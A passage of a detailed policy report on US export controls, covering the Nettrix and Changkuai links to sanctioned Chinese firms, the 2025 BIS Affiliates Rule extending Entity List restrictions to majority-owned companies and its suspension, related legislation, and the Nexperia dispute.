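- Its other customers included universities that host defence laboratories, and cybersecurity firms that work with the military.

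Nettrix denied helping Sugon get around US sanctions or being part of a network connected to the academy, and said its sales had broken no rules. Sugon had told investors that February that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding ties to it. It told the Times it had laid off hundreds of employees after the listing. The American suppliers said they complied with the law, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over 100 million shipped to China*.

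Nettrix may well have been right on the narrow legal point, since it had no entry of its own. One would also expect two firms to share customers when a sales team moves from one to the other. The shared site is stronger evidence, because neighbours can easily exchange staff, parts and finished machines, but it does not show who was in charge.

Asia Times goes further and describes Sugon's president Li Jun and Nie as still being Qin's bosses. It bases this on an investment partnership that all three belong to, which owned 12.86 percent of Hygon. Qin held 1.11 percent of the partnership, or about 0.14 percent of Hygon. Her stake was worth 259 million yuan in 2024, which gave her a strong financial interest in Hygon's performance. But the partnership doesn't give Li or Nie any power over Nettrix, whose shareholders have never been made public.

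### Five years and three months

BIS listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025, five years and three months after its founding and less than eight months after the Times investigation. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) bases the listing on Nettrix's part in developing exascale supercomputers and the "significant manufacturing capabilities" it provided to Sugon, not on who founded it. BIS listed Suma and two other manufacturers on the same grounds. It reviews licence applications for all four under a policy of denial, and the licence requirement also covers certain foreign-made products.

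The new entry lists 30 addresses for Nettrix. One of them, No. 15 Haitai Huake Street in Tianjin, had been in Sugon's entry since 2019. Another, No. 88 Nansong Road in Kunshan, is also an address of Suma. The notice does not show when Nettrix began using either site. If Nettrix was at the Tianjin site early on, a supplier that compared its customer's addresses with the Entity List would have found a red flag.

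BIS didn't have to wait for proof of supercomputer work. In 2019 it had listed Hygon as a significant risk because of Sugon's stake. It could have argued that a company with some 200 of Sugon's former employees posed a similar risk. That argument would have been weaker than one based on ownership, but the facts were not hidden, since Qin was giving interviews about the new company by April 2020.

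Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary under Biden, blamed limited resources and called the work "an enormously difficult job". BIS had an annual budget of $191 million. Sinocism's *US closes some tech export control*, a commentary on the 2025 notice, calls Nettrix an effective cutout for Sugon and asks why Raimondo's department left a known gap open. Limited funding probably explains part of the delay, since BIS has thousands of Chinese firms to watch, but it is a poor explanation for the months after a national newspaper had set out the evidence. The committee may also have discussed Nettrix earlier and failed to agree, as it did over Honor, but its deliberations are confidential.

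Nettrix had time to build a large business before it was listed in 2025, and the listing could not undo the server sales it had already made. A listing in 2020 would have come when Nettrix was still a start-up looking for suppliers.

### Changkuai

Nettrix may already have a successor. In 2026, The Wire China found Changkuai Computing Information Industry, a Beijing company, among Nvidia's partners. Changkuai states on its website that it was founded in 2023. Every website operating in China needs a registration number from the industry ministry. The number on Changkuai's site is registered to Hygon, which displays the same number on its own site.

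Changkuai has applied for ten patents since August 2025, five months after BIS listed Nettrix. Every application lists the same three inventors, Chen Yong, Deng Jianting and Chen Ying, whose names also appear on patents that Sugon and Nettrix filed. Changkuai and Nettrix also market their servers in almost identical words. None of the four companies answered The Wire China's questions.

Chen Yong and Chen Ying are common names, so a match on either alone would be weak evidence, but it is much less likely that three different people with the same three names worked together at another server company. A more plausible innocent explanation is that the inventors changed jobs after Nettrix lost its suppliers. Companies also copy each other's advertising, or sell machines from the same manufacturer under different brands. The registration number is harder to explain innocently because it connects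 Changkuai directly to a listed company, although a careless web designer could have copied it from another site.

Together, these facts give a supplier good reason to investigate before selling Changkuai anything. They don't show that Changkuai has passed American products to a listed firm, or even that it has received any. Changkuai was also set up about two years before Nettrix was listed, which complicates the theory that it replaced Nettrix. Someone might have prepared a replacement in advance, as North Korea did with some of its new shipowners, but Changkuai may equally have started with another purpose.

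The Wire China found a similar pattern at Rithmax, another Nvidia partner. Rithmax shares telephone numbers with subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker that BIS listed in 2023, and at least 22 names on its patent applications match those of inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. It also uses Inspur's wording to market four servers. On paper, government bodies own all of Rithmax, with local funds in Xiamen among the main investors, so a compliance officer who checked only its shareholders would find no connection to Inspur.

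BIS does not appear to have listed Changkuai. It has made few additions of any kind lately, which many people see as part of a wider inability to act, according to Malay Mail (2026).

### Which test would have caught them

The table applies the tests of legal identity, 50 percent ownership and control to the public evidence on each company.

| Company | Same legal person as a listed firm? | At least half owned by listed firms? | Controlled by a listed firm? |
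|---|---|---|---|
| Honor | No | Before the sale in 2020; not since, by Huawei's account | No public evidence since the sale |
| xFusion | No | Before the sale in 2021; no sign of it since | No public evidence since the sale |
| Nettrix | No | Unknown, but Sugon denies holding shares | Possible, but unproven |
| Changkuai | Probably not, despite the shared registration number | Unknown | Possible, on thin evidence |

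Legal identity is a useful test when a listed institution buys under another name. In the notice that listed Sugon, BIS also added an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which had been placing orders as "Hunan Guofang Keji University". Nettrix was a new company with its own staff and contracts, so listing it as an alias of Sugon would have been wrong unless the separation was a pretence.

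A 50 percent rule would have restricted Honor and xFusion only until Huawei sold them, which is sensible if the sales were genuine. The rule would not have covered Nettrix if Sugon's statement is true, but outsiders cannot check the statement without a list of shareholders.

A control test comes closest to addressing the suspicion about Nettrix, but an exporter would have struggled to apply it. Nettrix's manufacturing for Sugon could mean that it followed instructions from Sugon's management, but it could equally reflect an ordinary supply contract. The public record on Nettrix covers only careers, addresses and customers, whereas the US government had seized papers and an organisation chart in the case of the Iranian opposition groups.

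A broader test could cover any new company that carries on a listed firm's business with largely the same people, products and customers. It would have covered Nettrix from its first day, but also Honor and xFusion after Huawei had sold them, which would have removed the incentive for a real divestment. Regulators would then have to decide how many former employees make a company a successor. That is easy when two hundred people leave together within six months of a listing, but harder when three engineers move to Changkuai.

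A listing is meant to deprive a firm of technology, and a firm without technology lays people off. Its employees do nothing unlawful by taking another job or starting a company, even if they do so to work with American chips again. If BIS restricted every firm that hired them, many would have little choice but to stay with the listed firm or join one that no longer needs American suppliers, which would do little to serve the purpose of the listing.

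Setting conditions for new companies could separate honest successors from fronts better than checking their origins. A new company might have to disclose its shareholders, keep separate premises and let inspectors check where its chips go. OFAC could impose such terms on Rusal because Rusal was on its list and wanted to leave. BIS lacked that leverage over Honor, xFusion and, in its early years, Nettrix, because they could already buy what they needed.

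## The 2025 Affiliates Rule: extending listings to majority-owned companies

Many companies that are not on the Entity List are openly owned by one that is. Under the legally distinct standard, exporters could supply these subsidiaries without an Entity List licence. The Affiliates Rule ended this on 29 September 2025 by extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. The US government suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

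### Why BIS changed its standard

BIS objected to the old standard because a listed company could set up a new foreign company and use it to trick exporters into supplying goods that the listed company could not buy itself. Keeping up with such companies also took BIS a great deal of effort. It often had to publish further rules naming affiliates of firms already on the list, as it had with Huawei, and the listed firms could then register new affiliates. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS called the gap a "significant loophole".

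BIS set the threshold at 50 percent because OFAC already used that figure. It reasoned that exporters should already have been checking their customers' ownership for sanctions purposes, so a matching threshold would be easier to adopt than a lower one. BIS also followed OFAC in testing ownership rather than control. In its FAQs at the time, BIS explained that control is harder to measure, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025).

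The rule took effect on the day BIS released it. US export control law let BIS skip the usual consultation, so it invited comments only afterwards, with a deadline of 29 October. Among other things, it asked whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent.

### Whom the rule covers

The rule applies to foreign companies owned by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List (which names certain foreign companies with military customers or uses), or the part of the SDN List for which BIS has its own licence requirements. BIS had previously used the legally distinct standard for that part of the SDN List too, so OFAC could treat a sanctioned company's subsidiary as blocked while BIS did not restrict it. This mattered when a foreign trader with no other American ties re-exported American goods.

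BIS calculates ownership much as OFAC does. The rule restricts a customer if listed parties together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through companies in which they also own at least 50 percent.

Stakes also add up across the three lists. In an example from Gibson Dunn, an Entity List company and a Military End-User List company each own 20 percent of a business, and a sanctioned person covered by the rule owns 10 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the business is restricted, although OFAC would not block it over a 10 percent stake.

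Entity List entries differ in severity, so BIS also adopted a "rule of most restrictiveness". A company with several listed owners is subject to the strictest licence requirement and review policy that applies to any of them.

In BIS's example, exporters need a licence to send company A anything that is subject to US export rules, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. For company B, they need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides case by case. A owns 35 percent of company C, and B owns 15 percent. Their combined 50 percent stake is enough to restrict C, and A's stricter terms apply. Exporters therefore need a licence to sell C even an ordinary EAR99 product, which they could sell to B without one.

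C owns half of D, so D is restricted on the same terms as C, unless D has another listed owner with stricter terms. A's economic share in D is only 17.5 percent (0.35 × 0.50).

BIS added that the result for C would be the same if A and B swapped stakes. The last two rows below extend the example.

| A's stake in C | B's stake in C | Total | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15% | 50% | Restricted on A's terms |
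| 15% | 35% | 50% | Restricted on A's terms |
| 1% | 49% | 50% | Restricted on A's terms |
| 34% | 15% | 49% | Not automatically restricted |

The result in the third row follows from the rule's text, though it may look absurd. Gibson Dunn agrees that any stake held by a listed owner passes that owner's stricter terms on to the company. BIS presumably wanted to avoid judging which owner matters most, but the rule lets a small shareholder with no influence determine what a company may buy.

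The same approach applies to foreign-made goods. In a second example, a company whose entry carries footnote 3, a marker for Russian and Belarusian military procurement, owns 35 percent of G. A footnote 1 company, such as Huawei, owns another 15 percent, which brings the total to the 50 percent threshold. G comes under both foreign direct product rules, so a factory outside the United States has to check its goods against both.

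The rule is stricter about licence exceptions. JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station, can receive certain goods under a government exception, and so can a company it half owns. But exporters can't use the exception if that company also has a listed owner the exception doesn't cover.

### When ownership is unclear

BIS enforces the rule by strict liability, as it does ordinary listings, so an exporter can break it without knowing who owns the customer. This is harsher than strict liability for dealing with a named company, because the list of names is public but the exporter may have no reliable way to find out who a customer's shareholders are.

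BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for cases where a customer has a listed owner but the exporter does not know the size of the owner's stake. The exporter must find out the percentage or, if it can't, apply for a licence unless an exception is available. In the application, the exporter must name the listed owner and explain how it searched and why the search failed. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application and tells the exporter that no licence is needed.

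A known minority stake does not trigger the licence requirement, but BIS treats a significant one as a red flag, along with other ties such as shared directors. In the last row of the table, an exporter could sell to C, but only after checking that the goods would not end up with A or B. BIS also warned that it might list such companies by name later.

An exporter is in the most difficult position when it sees no sign of a listed owner. If Sugon had secretly held 60 percent of Nettrix, Red Flag 29 would not have required a supplier unaware of any listed shareholder to apply for a licence, but each unlicensed sale would still have been a violation. BIS advised exporters in this situation to run a compliance programme suited to the risk. ArentFox Schiff complained that BIS had not explained how much research it expected when nothing looked suspicious, or how it would decide an application if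 BIS could not determine the ownership either.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule extends restrictions from a listed firm to its subsidiaries, but not to its parent. If BIS lists a subsidiary, its parent remains unrestricted, as Kharon notes, and so do the parent's other subsidiaries. BIS only advises caution with parents. A corporate group could therefore keep buying through a sister company of the listed firm, as long as the goods did not reach the listed firm.

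American companies are exempt from the rule even if a listed firm owns all their shares, whereas OFAC's rule has no such exemption. According to Gibson Dunn, the rules differ because OFAC blocks a sanctioned person's property wherever it is, while BIS wants to stop goods from being diverted abroad. Sending goods from an American subsidiary to its listed parent still requires a licence. But a seller delivering to the subsidiary within the United States does not have to treat it as a listed party, which later mattered for Aivres, a server company in California.

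BIS also exempted subsidiaries of companies that are restricted only because they use a listed address. If BIS has listed an office suite in Hong Kong, a trader registered there is restricted, but a factory that the trader owns in another city is not. BIS reasoned that subsidiaries elsewhere may not pose the same risk.

The rule also does not cover every US list. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods it could not check, because a failed check on a parent may reveal little about a subsidiary. It left out people under denial orders, who have lost their export privileges, because a separate procedure for adding related persons to those orders gives the related persons notice and a chance to respond. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the rule does not cover affiliates of companies that appear only on the Defense Department's list of Chinese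 military companies.

### Exclusions and a temporary licence

A restricted subsidiary can ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it by modifying its owner's entry. The committee can also exempt all of a listed company's affiliates if it finds no significant risk that they will pass goods back to the company. Both options preserve some of the selectivity that Matthew Axelrod saw as the advantage of listing companies by name. But the rule reverses the default by restricting a subsidiary until the committee agrees to release it.

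That reversal is important because modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a harmless subsidiary under restriction.

If BIS granted a request, it would record the exclusion in the parent's entry, so the subsidiary's name would appear on the Entity List for the first time. Gibson Dunn expected some compliance staff to see the name and refuse to deal with the subsidiary without reading that it was exempt.

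BIS softened the start of the rule with a temporary general licence, which let exporters make certain sales without applying for a licence. It covered sales to restricted affiliates in two groups of countries, mostly US allies and partners, and to joint ventures with companies headquartered in those countries or the United States. The joint ventures could be anywhere except a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. The temporary licence was to expire on 28 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Goods already on their way when the rule took effect could continue until 29 October.

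### How many companies it would restrict

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 additional licence applications a year. Its separate estimates were 170 for the Entity List, 55 for sanctioned persons, 30 for the Military End-User List and 5 for foreign-made goods, minus 10 because of the temporary licence. These add up to 250, and BIS did not explain the difference. It also expected 35 requests for exclusion.

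The change looks minor by these numbers, and BIS classified the rule as not "significant" for White House review. It estimated that a licence application takes 29.4 minutes and an exclusion request 15 hours. By those figures, the rule would add about 645 hours of paperwork a year across all applicants. Half an hour may be enough to fill in a form, but hardly enough to also trace a customer's owners through several countries.

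WireScreen (2025) reached a far larger count of more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would restrict because of their owners. Roughly 1,300 China-related parties were already on the Entity List. BIS expected about one application for every 80 entities in WireScreen's count.

WireScreen sells data on who owns Chinese companies, so it profits if exporters believe they need such data. Its total also includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, and its announcement does not give the number still active. About a third of Entity List companies had at least one active majority-owned subsidiary, so most of the newly restricted businesses probably belonged to a few hundred large groups.

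Other counts do little to resolve the question. Kharon predicted that the rule would cover many thousands of companies in nearly 100 jurisdictions, in addition to the 3,396 parties then on the list. It found that almost none of these companies had ever appeared on a government list. But Kharon sells screening data too. The Wire China, using WireScreen's figures, reported that Huawei alone had 131 unlisted subsidiaries in summer 2025. This is not an independent check, because WireScreen's chief executive, David Barboza, also founded The Wire China. No government agency or university appears to have published its own count.

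Both estimates can be roughly right, because one counts entities and the other counts licence applications. Many of the 20,000 entities may be dormant or may never buy anything subject to US export controls. Exporters may also drop a restricted customer instead of applying for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. The low number of applications that BIS forecasts could therefore mean that the rule affects little trade or that it stops a lot of it.

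The six weeks in which the rule applied don't help much either. The temporary licence covered some of the affected trade throughout, and most of the period fell within a government shutdown. ArentFox Schiff said BIS's instructions for applicants would be more useful once the government reopened and resumed processing applications.

### Exporters' objections and the replies

Exporters' main objection was that the rule shifted BIS's research onto them. Gibson Dunn, where Axelrod now practises, pointed out that BIS can draw on classified intelligence, embassy reports and information from foreign governments. An exporter has company registers and whatever the customer chooses to disclose. The Affiliates Rule makes every supplier repeat research that BIS does once for everyone when it lists a subsidiary by name.

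Smaller firms had relied on the Consolidated Screening List, a free government database that combines the main US lists. BIS acknowledged that the database would no longer identify every restricted company and suggested that private vendors could find the rest. Large manufacturers and banks often subscribe to these vendors' services already, but a small distributor with thousands of customers may not, and its profit on each sale may be too low to pay for research into who owns the buyer.

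Paying for data does not solve the problem when the underlying records are poor, as they now are in Russia. China's public register is often incomplete too, and commercial databases have the same gaps. Chinese companies might also refuse to answer an American supplier's questions, citing their country's laws against foreign sanctions.

Gibson Dunn expected many suppliers to respond by avoiding anyone connected to a listed company, including customers they could lawfully serve. It also found a conflict with OFAC's licences. Suppose a sanctioned person covered by the rule owns half of a company, and an Entity List firm owns another 10 percent. Even if an OFAC general licence allowed a sale to the company, the supplier would still need a BIS licence under the requirements that apply to the Entity List firm.

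Supporters replied that listing subsidiaries one by one was worse. As The Wire China summarised their case, Chinese companies had been setting up subsidiaries faster than the Commerce Department could list them, and each one could buy freely until officials noticed it. The rule's restrictions apply to a new subsidiary from the day it is incorporated. BIS added that exporters should be able to manage the burden because they had years of experience with OFAC's rule.

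The rule's supporters have the better case on wholly owned subsidiaries. Two of SMIC's largest subsidiaries did not exist when BIS listed SMIC, and it is reasonable to expect an exporter asked to supply a chip factory worth billions of dollars to check who owns it. Exporters' experience with OFAC's ownership rule is a weaker answer to concerns about compliance costs, because the Affiliates Rule adds thousands of companies to check, many of them in large Chinese groups. BIS could lower those costs by publishing the affiliates it already knows about, but it has said only that it might.

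A listed company that owns 51 percent of a subsidiary can take it outside the rule's scope by selling 2 percent to a friendly investor, as many Russian owners did under OFAC's rule. With a threshold of 25 percent, it would have to sell much more. But exporters would then have to trace smaller stakes, which are harder to find, and the restriction would apply to more companies in which a listed firm is just a passive investor. Exporters would also have to work with two thresholds instead of one. BIS left room for a tougher version by referring, in one heading of its explanation, to the need for the Affiliates Rule "or a stricter rule". It has not responded to the public comments on the threshold or anything else. When it suspended the rule, and again when it extended the suspension a year later, it said that it had not considered the comments and would do so in future rulemaking.

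### China's own 50 percent provision

The rule immediately restricted businesses outside China too, including the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which a listed Chinese company owned. Ten days later, on 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced export controls that used much the same methods.

The ministry's Announcement No. 61 required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of them. The comparable US threshold for American content is usually 25 percent. Goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology could also need a licence, as under the American foreign direct product rule.

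China keeps its own export control list and a watch list of foreign companies. Under the announcement, the ministry would in principle refuse licences for buyers on either list, and for subsidiaries and branches in which they held 50 percent or more. A European magnet buyer half owned by an American defence contractor could therefore lose its supply if China had listed the contractor. The provision was much shorter than BIS's rule and did not explain how to treat a company with several listed owners holding smaller stakes. It also covered only the rare earth items in the announcement, whereas the Affiliates Rule could restrict anything subject to US export rules.

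Companies that sold in both markets would have had to check their customers' owners against two governments' lists. One government's rules could also have required a supplier to obtain information that a customer could not safely give under the other's. China had scheduled the controls on foreign-made goods for 1 December, but the two governments reached a truce before then.

### The suspension and its extension

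American and Chinese negotiators settled the outline of the truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October 2025. The Trump administration announced on 1 November that it would suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of the deal, according to Mondaq. China agreed to suspend its October rare earth controls for a year. It also suspended its 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need these materials.

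BIS's formal notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), removed the rule's changes from 10 November 2025 and scheduled their automatic return a year later. BIS gave no security reason in the notice for the pause. Six weeks earlier it had argued that the old standard did not adequately protect national security, but it now restored that standard while it continued "to evaluate" the issue. The administration could reply that access to rare earths is also a security interest, and that the US suspended the rule for a year to secure it. Either way, whether a listing extended to a subsidiary now depended on trade relations as well as on the risk the subsidiary posed.

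The rule did not return on schedule. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the wider arrangement to 10 January 2027, as Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* in the state-run Global Times. BIS filed its extension on 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end. Exporters that had waited for the official text therefore learned less than a week ahead that they would not need to resume ownership checks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the extension as part of the truce.

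On 9 November, China extended its side of the deal for two months, keeping suspended a 24 percent tariff on American goods, special port fees and restrictions on 27 American entities. Sixteen of these entities are under Chinese export controls, and the other eleven are on China's "unreliable entity list", which can restrict their trade with the country. Chinese firms still have to apply before dealing with them, but the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other materials to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

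BIS has still introduced other controls during the truce. On 16 November 2026, it issued a rule on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that let customers use computing power remotely, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return when the suspension ends on 10 January. Exporters could then face a harder start than in 2025, because the temporary general licence had a fixed expiry date in November 2025. Restoring the old text would not revive the licence, so BIS would have to issue a new one.

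### Attempts to write the rule into law

BIS can suspend its own rule by publishing a notice, which it could not do with a statute. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill for a 50 percent rule in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025, two months before BIS acted. *H.R. 4530* (2025), the Stop Shells Act, would require the Commerce Department to restrict companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or Military End-User List. The department could exempt a company on national security grounds but would have to notify Congress within two days and explain why.

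Such a law would make a trade deal like the 2025 one more difficult. The department could still grant waivers one company at a time, but the bill gives it no power to suspend the whole requirement for a year.

The idea has support among senior House Republicans. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the day after the rule took effect that the committee wanted to put it into law, according to Inside Trade's *Foreign Affairs chair* (2025). Fortnam's *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create '50 percent' Entity List rule* (2025) reports that, after the suspension, Michael McCaul said he was preparing a bill too. McCaul noted that listed companies can get around restrictions by changing their names, though a 50 percent rule would not help exporters recognise a renamed company.

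Another House bill, the ADVERSARIES Act, would extend export controls to companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies and to their majority-owned affiliates, according to a summary on congress.wiki. It would cover some companies that BIS left out. The bill could also bring new restrictions for businesses in the United States with foreign owners, according to the summary.

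Senate Democrats tried to cancel the suspension. In March 2026, Elizabeth Warren and six colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) under a law that lets Congress overturn an agency's rules. Because the suspension was a rule, overturning it would have brought the Affiliates Rule back. The Senate Banking Committee did not act on the resolution, but supporters moved it to the Senate's calendar on 30 April with a petition that needs the support of 30 senators, according to Congress Docket's *S.J.Res. 112* (2026).

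The Senate does not appear to have voted on the resolution. Even if both chambers had passed it, President Trump could have vetoed it to protect the truce. It has also lost most of its purpose, because it concerns the one-year suspension that ended in November 2026. To cancel the current extension, senators would need a new resolution against BIS's second notice.

The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act (2026), which has advanced further in the House, would instead speed up decisions on proposals to add, remove or modify Entity List entries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026. Faster decisions could shorten delays like the one before BIS listed Nettrix, but officials would still have to find each subsidiary before proposing to list it.

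## Nexperia: a Dutch chipmaker caught through its owner

The Affiliates Rule also reached a large company in an allied country. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other basic chips. It employs over 12,500 people and ships more than 110 billion parts a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). Cars need these chips for airbags, lights and power systems. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, notes that carmakers can't easily switch suppliers because uncertified substitutes don't meet the same reliability standards.

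Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia in 2019 and owns it through a Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching Holding. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. When BIS listed Wingtech in December 2024, Nexperia (2025) responded that the licence requirements did not apply to it or its subsidiaries, which was correct under the legally distinct standard.

### The warnings of June 2025

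Nexperia's European managers had worried about their Chinese owner for some time. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that they asked the Dutch economics ministry in late 2023 to help the company gain recognition as a Dutch chipmaker. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing, but Zhang called the plans "unacceptable".

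By June 2025 the Dutch government knew that the United States was preparing a 50 percent rule. At a meeting on 12 June, American officials told their Dutch counterparts that Zhang's position was a problem and that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". The quotation is from minutes that the Amsterdam court cited, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) adds that the Americans wanted more separation between Nexperia and Wingtech. The law firm Orrick reads the minutes as describing what Nexperia would probably have to do to qualify for an exception to the rule.

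Zhang stayed, and the dispute escalated within days of the rule's release.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which restricts Nexperia because Wingtech owns it |
| 30 September | The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, places Nexperia under an emergency order without announcing it |
| 1 October | Nexperia managers go to the Enterprise Chamber, the company law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which takes its first measures the same day without hearing Wingtech |
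| 4 October | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors |
| 7 October | After a hearing, the court rules that Zhang may not act as a director and puts all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator |
| 12 October | The Dutch order becomes public |
| 1 November | The United States and China announce that chip exports from the Chinese plants will resume |
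| 10 November | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends his order |

Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no Dutch government had used before. His order required Nexperia, for up to a year, to get permission before relocating parts of the company or dismissing executives. The order did not transfer ownership, and normal production could continue.

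### The shortages

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where other plants cut, package and test the chips. Its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70 percent of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. If the share was the same by number of parts, the plant handled some 77 billion parts a year.

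China required a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers did not know how to get one or how long it would take, and some ran out of chips. Volkswagen and Volvo warned in October that factories might soon have to close. European car production lines stalled for several weeks, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Shipments picked up in November, but Tan writes that European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

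### What the US rule caused

The American restrictions probably had little to do with the missing chips. BIS's temporary licence still covered Nexperia's supplies when BIS suspended the rule, though perhaps not the Dongguan plant's own purchases of American goods, because the plant is in China. But even chips the plant had already finished could not leave China, because of the export measure China took in response to the Dutch order.

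It is harder to say how far the rule caused the Dutch order. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without consulting any other country. In a letter of 14 October, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and patents to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the Nexperia group. A second ministry letter, dated 19 November, describes plans to close or sharply reduce Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough had been transferred. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) gives a similar account, citing people close to the dispute who said that Zhang intended to ship machines out of Germany and Britain.

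The court had reasons for acting against Zhang that did not depend on export rules or on anything the Americans had said. As Nexperia's chief executive, he had the company order $200 million worth of wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of that amount. The judges found that this "bordered on recklessness".

Still, the timing suggests that the American and Dutch measures were related. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), the Dutch government told the court that it had been preparing its order before the US rule came out. But the ministry had known since June that the rule was coming. Orrick concludes that the order appears to have stemmed from the American action against Wingtech.

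The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary of its February 2026 ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, offers a more convincing link. The court found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting colleagues. He stopped keeping agreements with the ministry, cut back the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. The threat of the rule may therefore have prompted some of the conduct that Karremans cited as his reason for intervening. If so, Karremans could have had genuine reasons and still have acted because of the rule.

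His denial of American pressure should also be read with some caution. The Americans wanted a new chief executive, and the court removed Zhang at the managers' request. The Dutch order did not remove him, but the government joined the case and backed the request, as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed in a further letter in December. The ministry explained that suspending Zhang would reduce the risk that had led to the order.

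### One company in two parts

Suspending the rule lifted the American restrictions on Nexperia and helped calm the dispute between the governments. China began approving exports, and Karremans suspended his order in response, keeping only a duty to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge. The court's measures stayed in place because they rested on Dutch company law. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended until further notice.

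By then the company had split. Its Chinese unit had vowed to operate independently, according to Feng and Perez's *A timeline of the Sino-Dutch row over the control of chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia accuses managers in China of ignoring instructions from headquarters and refusing wafer deliveries on normal commercial terms. In Chinese accounts, the Dutch side is at fault for cutting off the wafers. Wingtech says it has respected its limits as a shareholder and done nothing to disrupt the business.

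Both parts have since looked for replacements. The Chinese unit began mass production on 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after losing its European wafers, its top executive said in the state-run China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, says some customers now want chips made without China, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He still thinks the two parts could reunite, but each new factory or supplier gives them less reason to do so.

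Wingtech and Nexperia are also suing each other. Wingtech is seeking up to $8 billion in international arbitration, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. In a separate case in Dongguan, it wants about 8 billion yuan ($1.18 billion) from Nexperia under a Chinese law against foreign sanctions. The court has frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia accuses Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units of building a rival supply chain and is claiming $2 billion from them, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

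On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most of the obligations carry fines of 5 million euros per violation or per day, up to 300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal. It says the ruling has no effect in China and warns that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A business partner that follows the Dutch ruling could therefore be sued in China.

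### What an exclusion could have done

The Dutch government says in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it tried to secure an exemption for Nexperia from the Affiliates Rule. The End-User Review Committee could have granted one by modifying Wingtech's entry.

If Commerce had proposed an exclusion on the day the rule appeared, the committee's usual 30-day limit would have required a vote by the end of October, about a month before the temporary licence was due to expire. But a government shutdown covered most of that time, and any one department could have blocked the exclusion or asked for more evidence.

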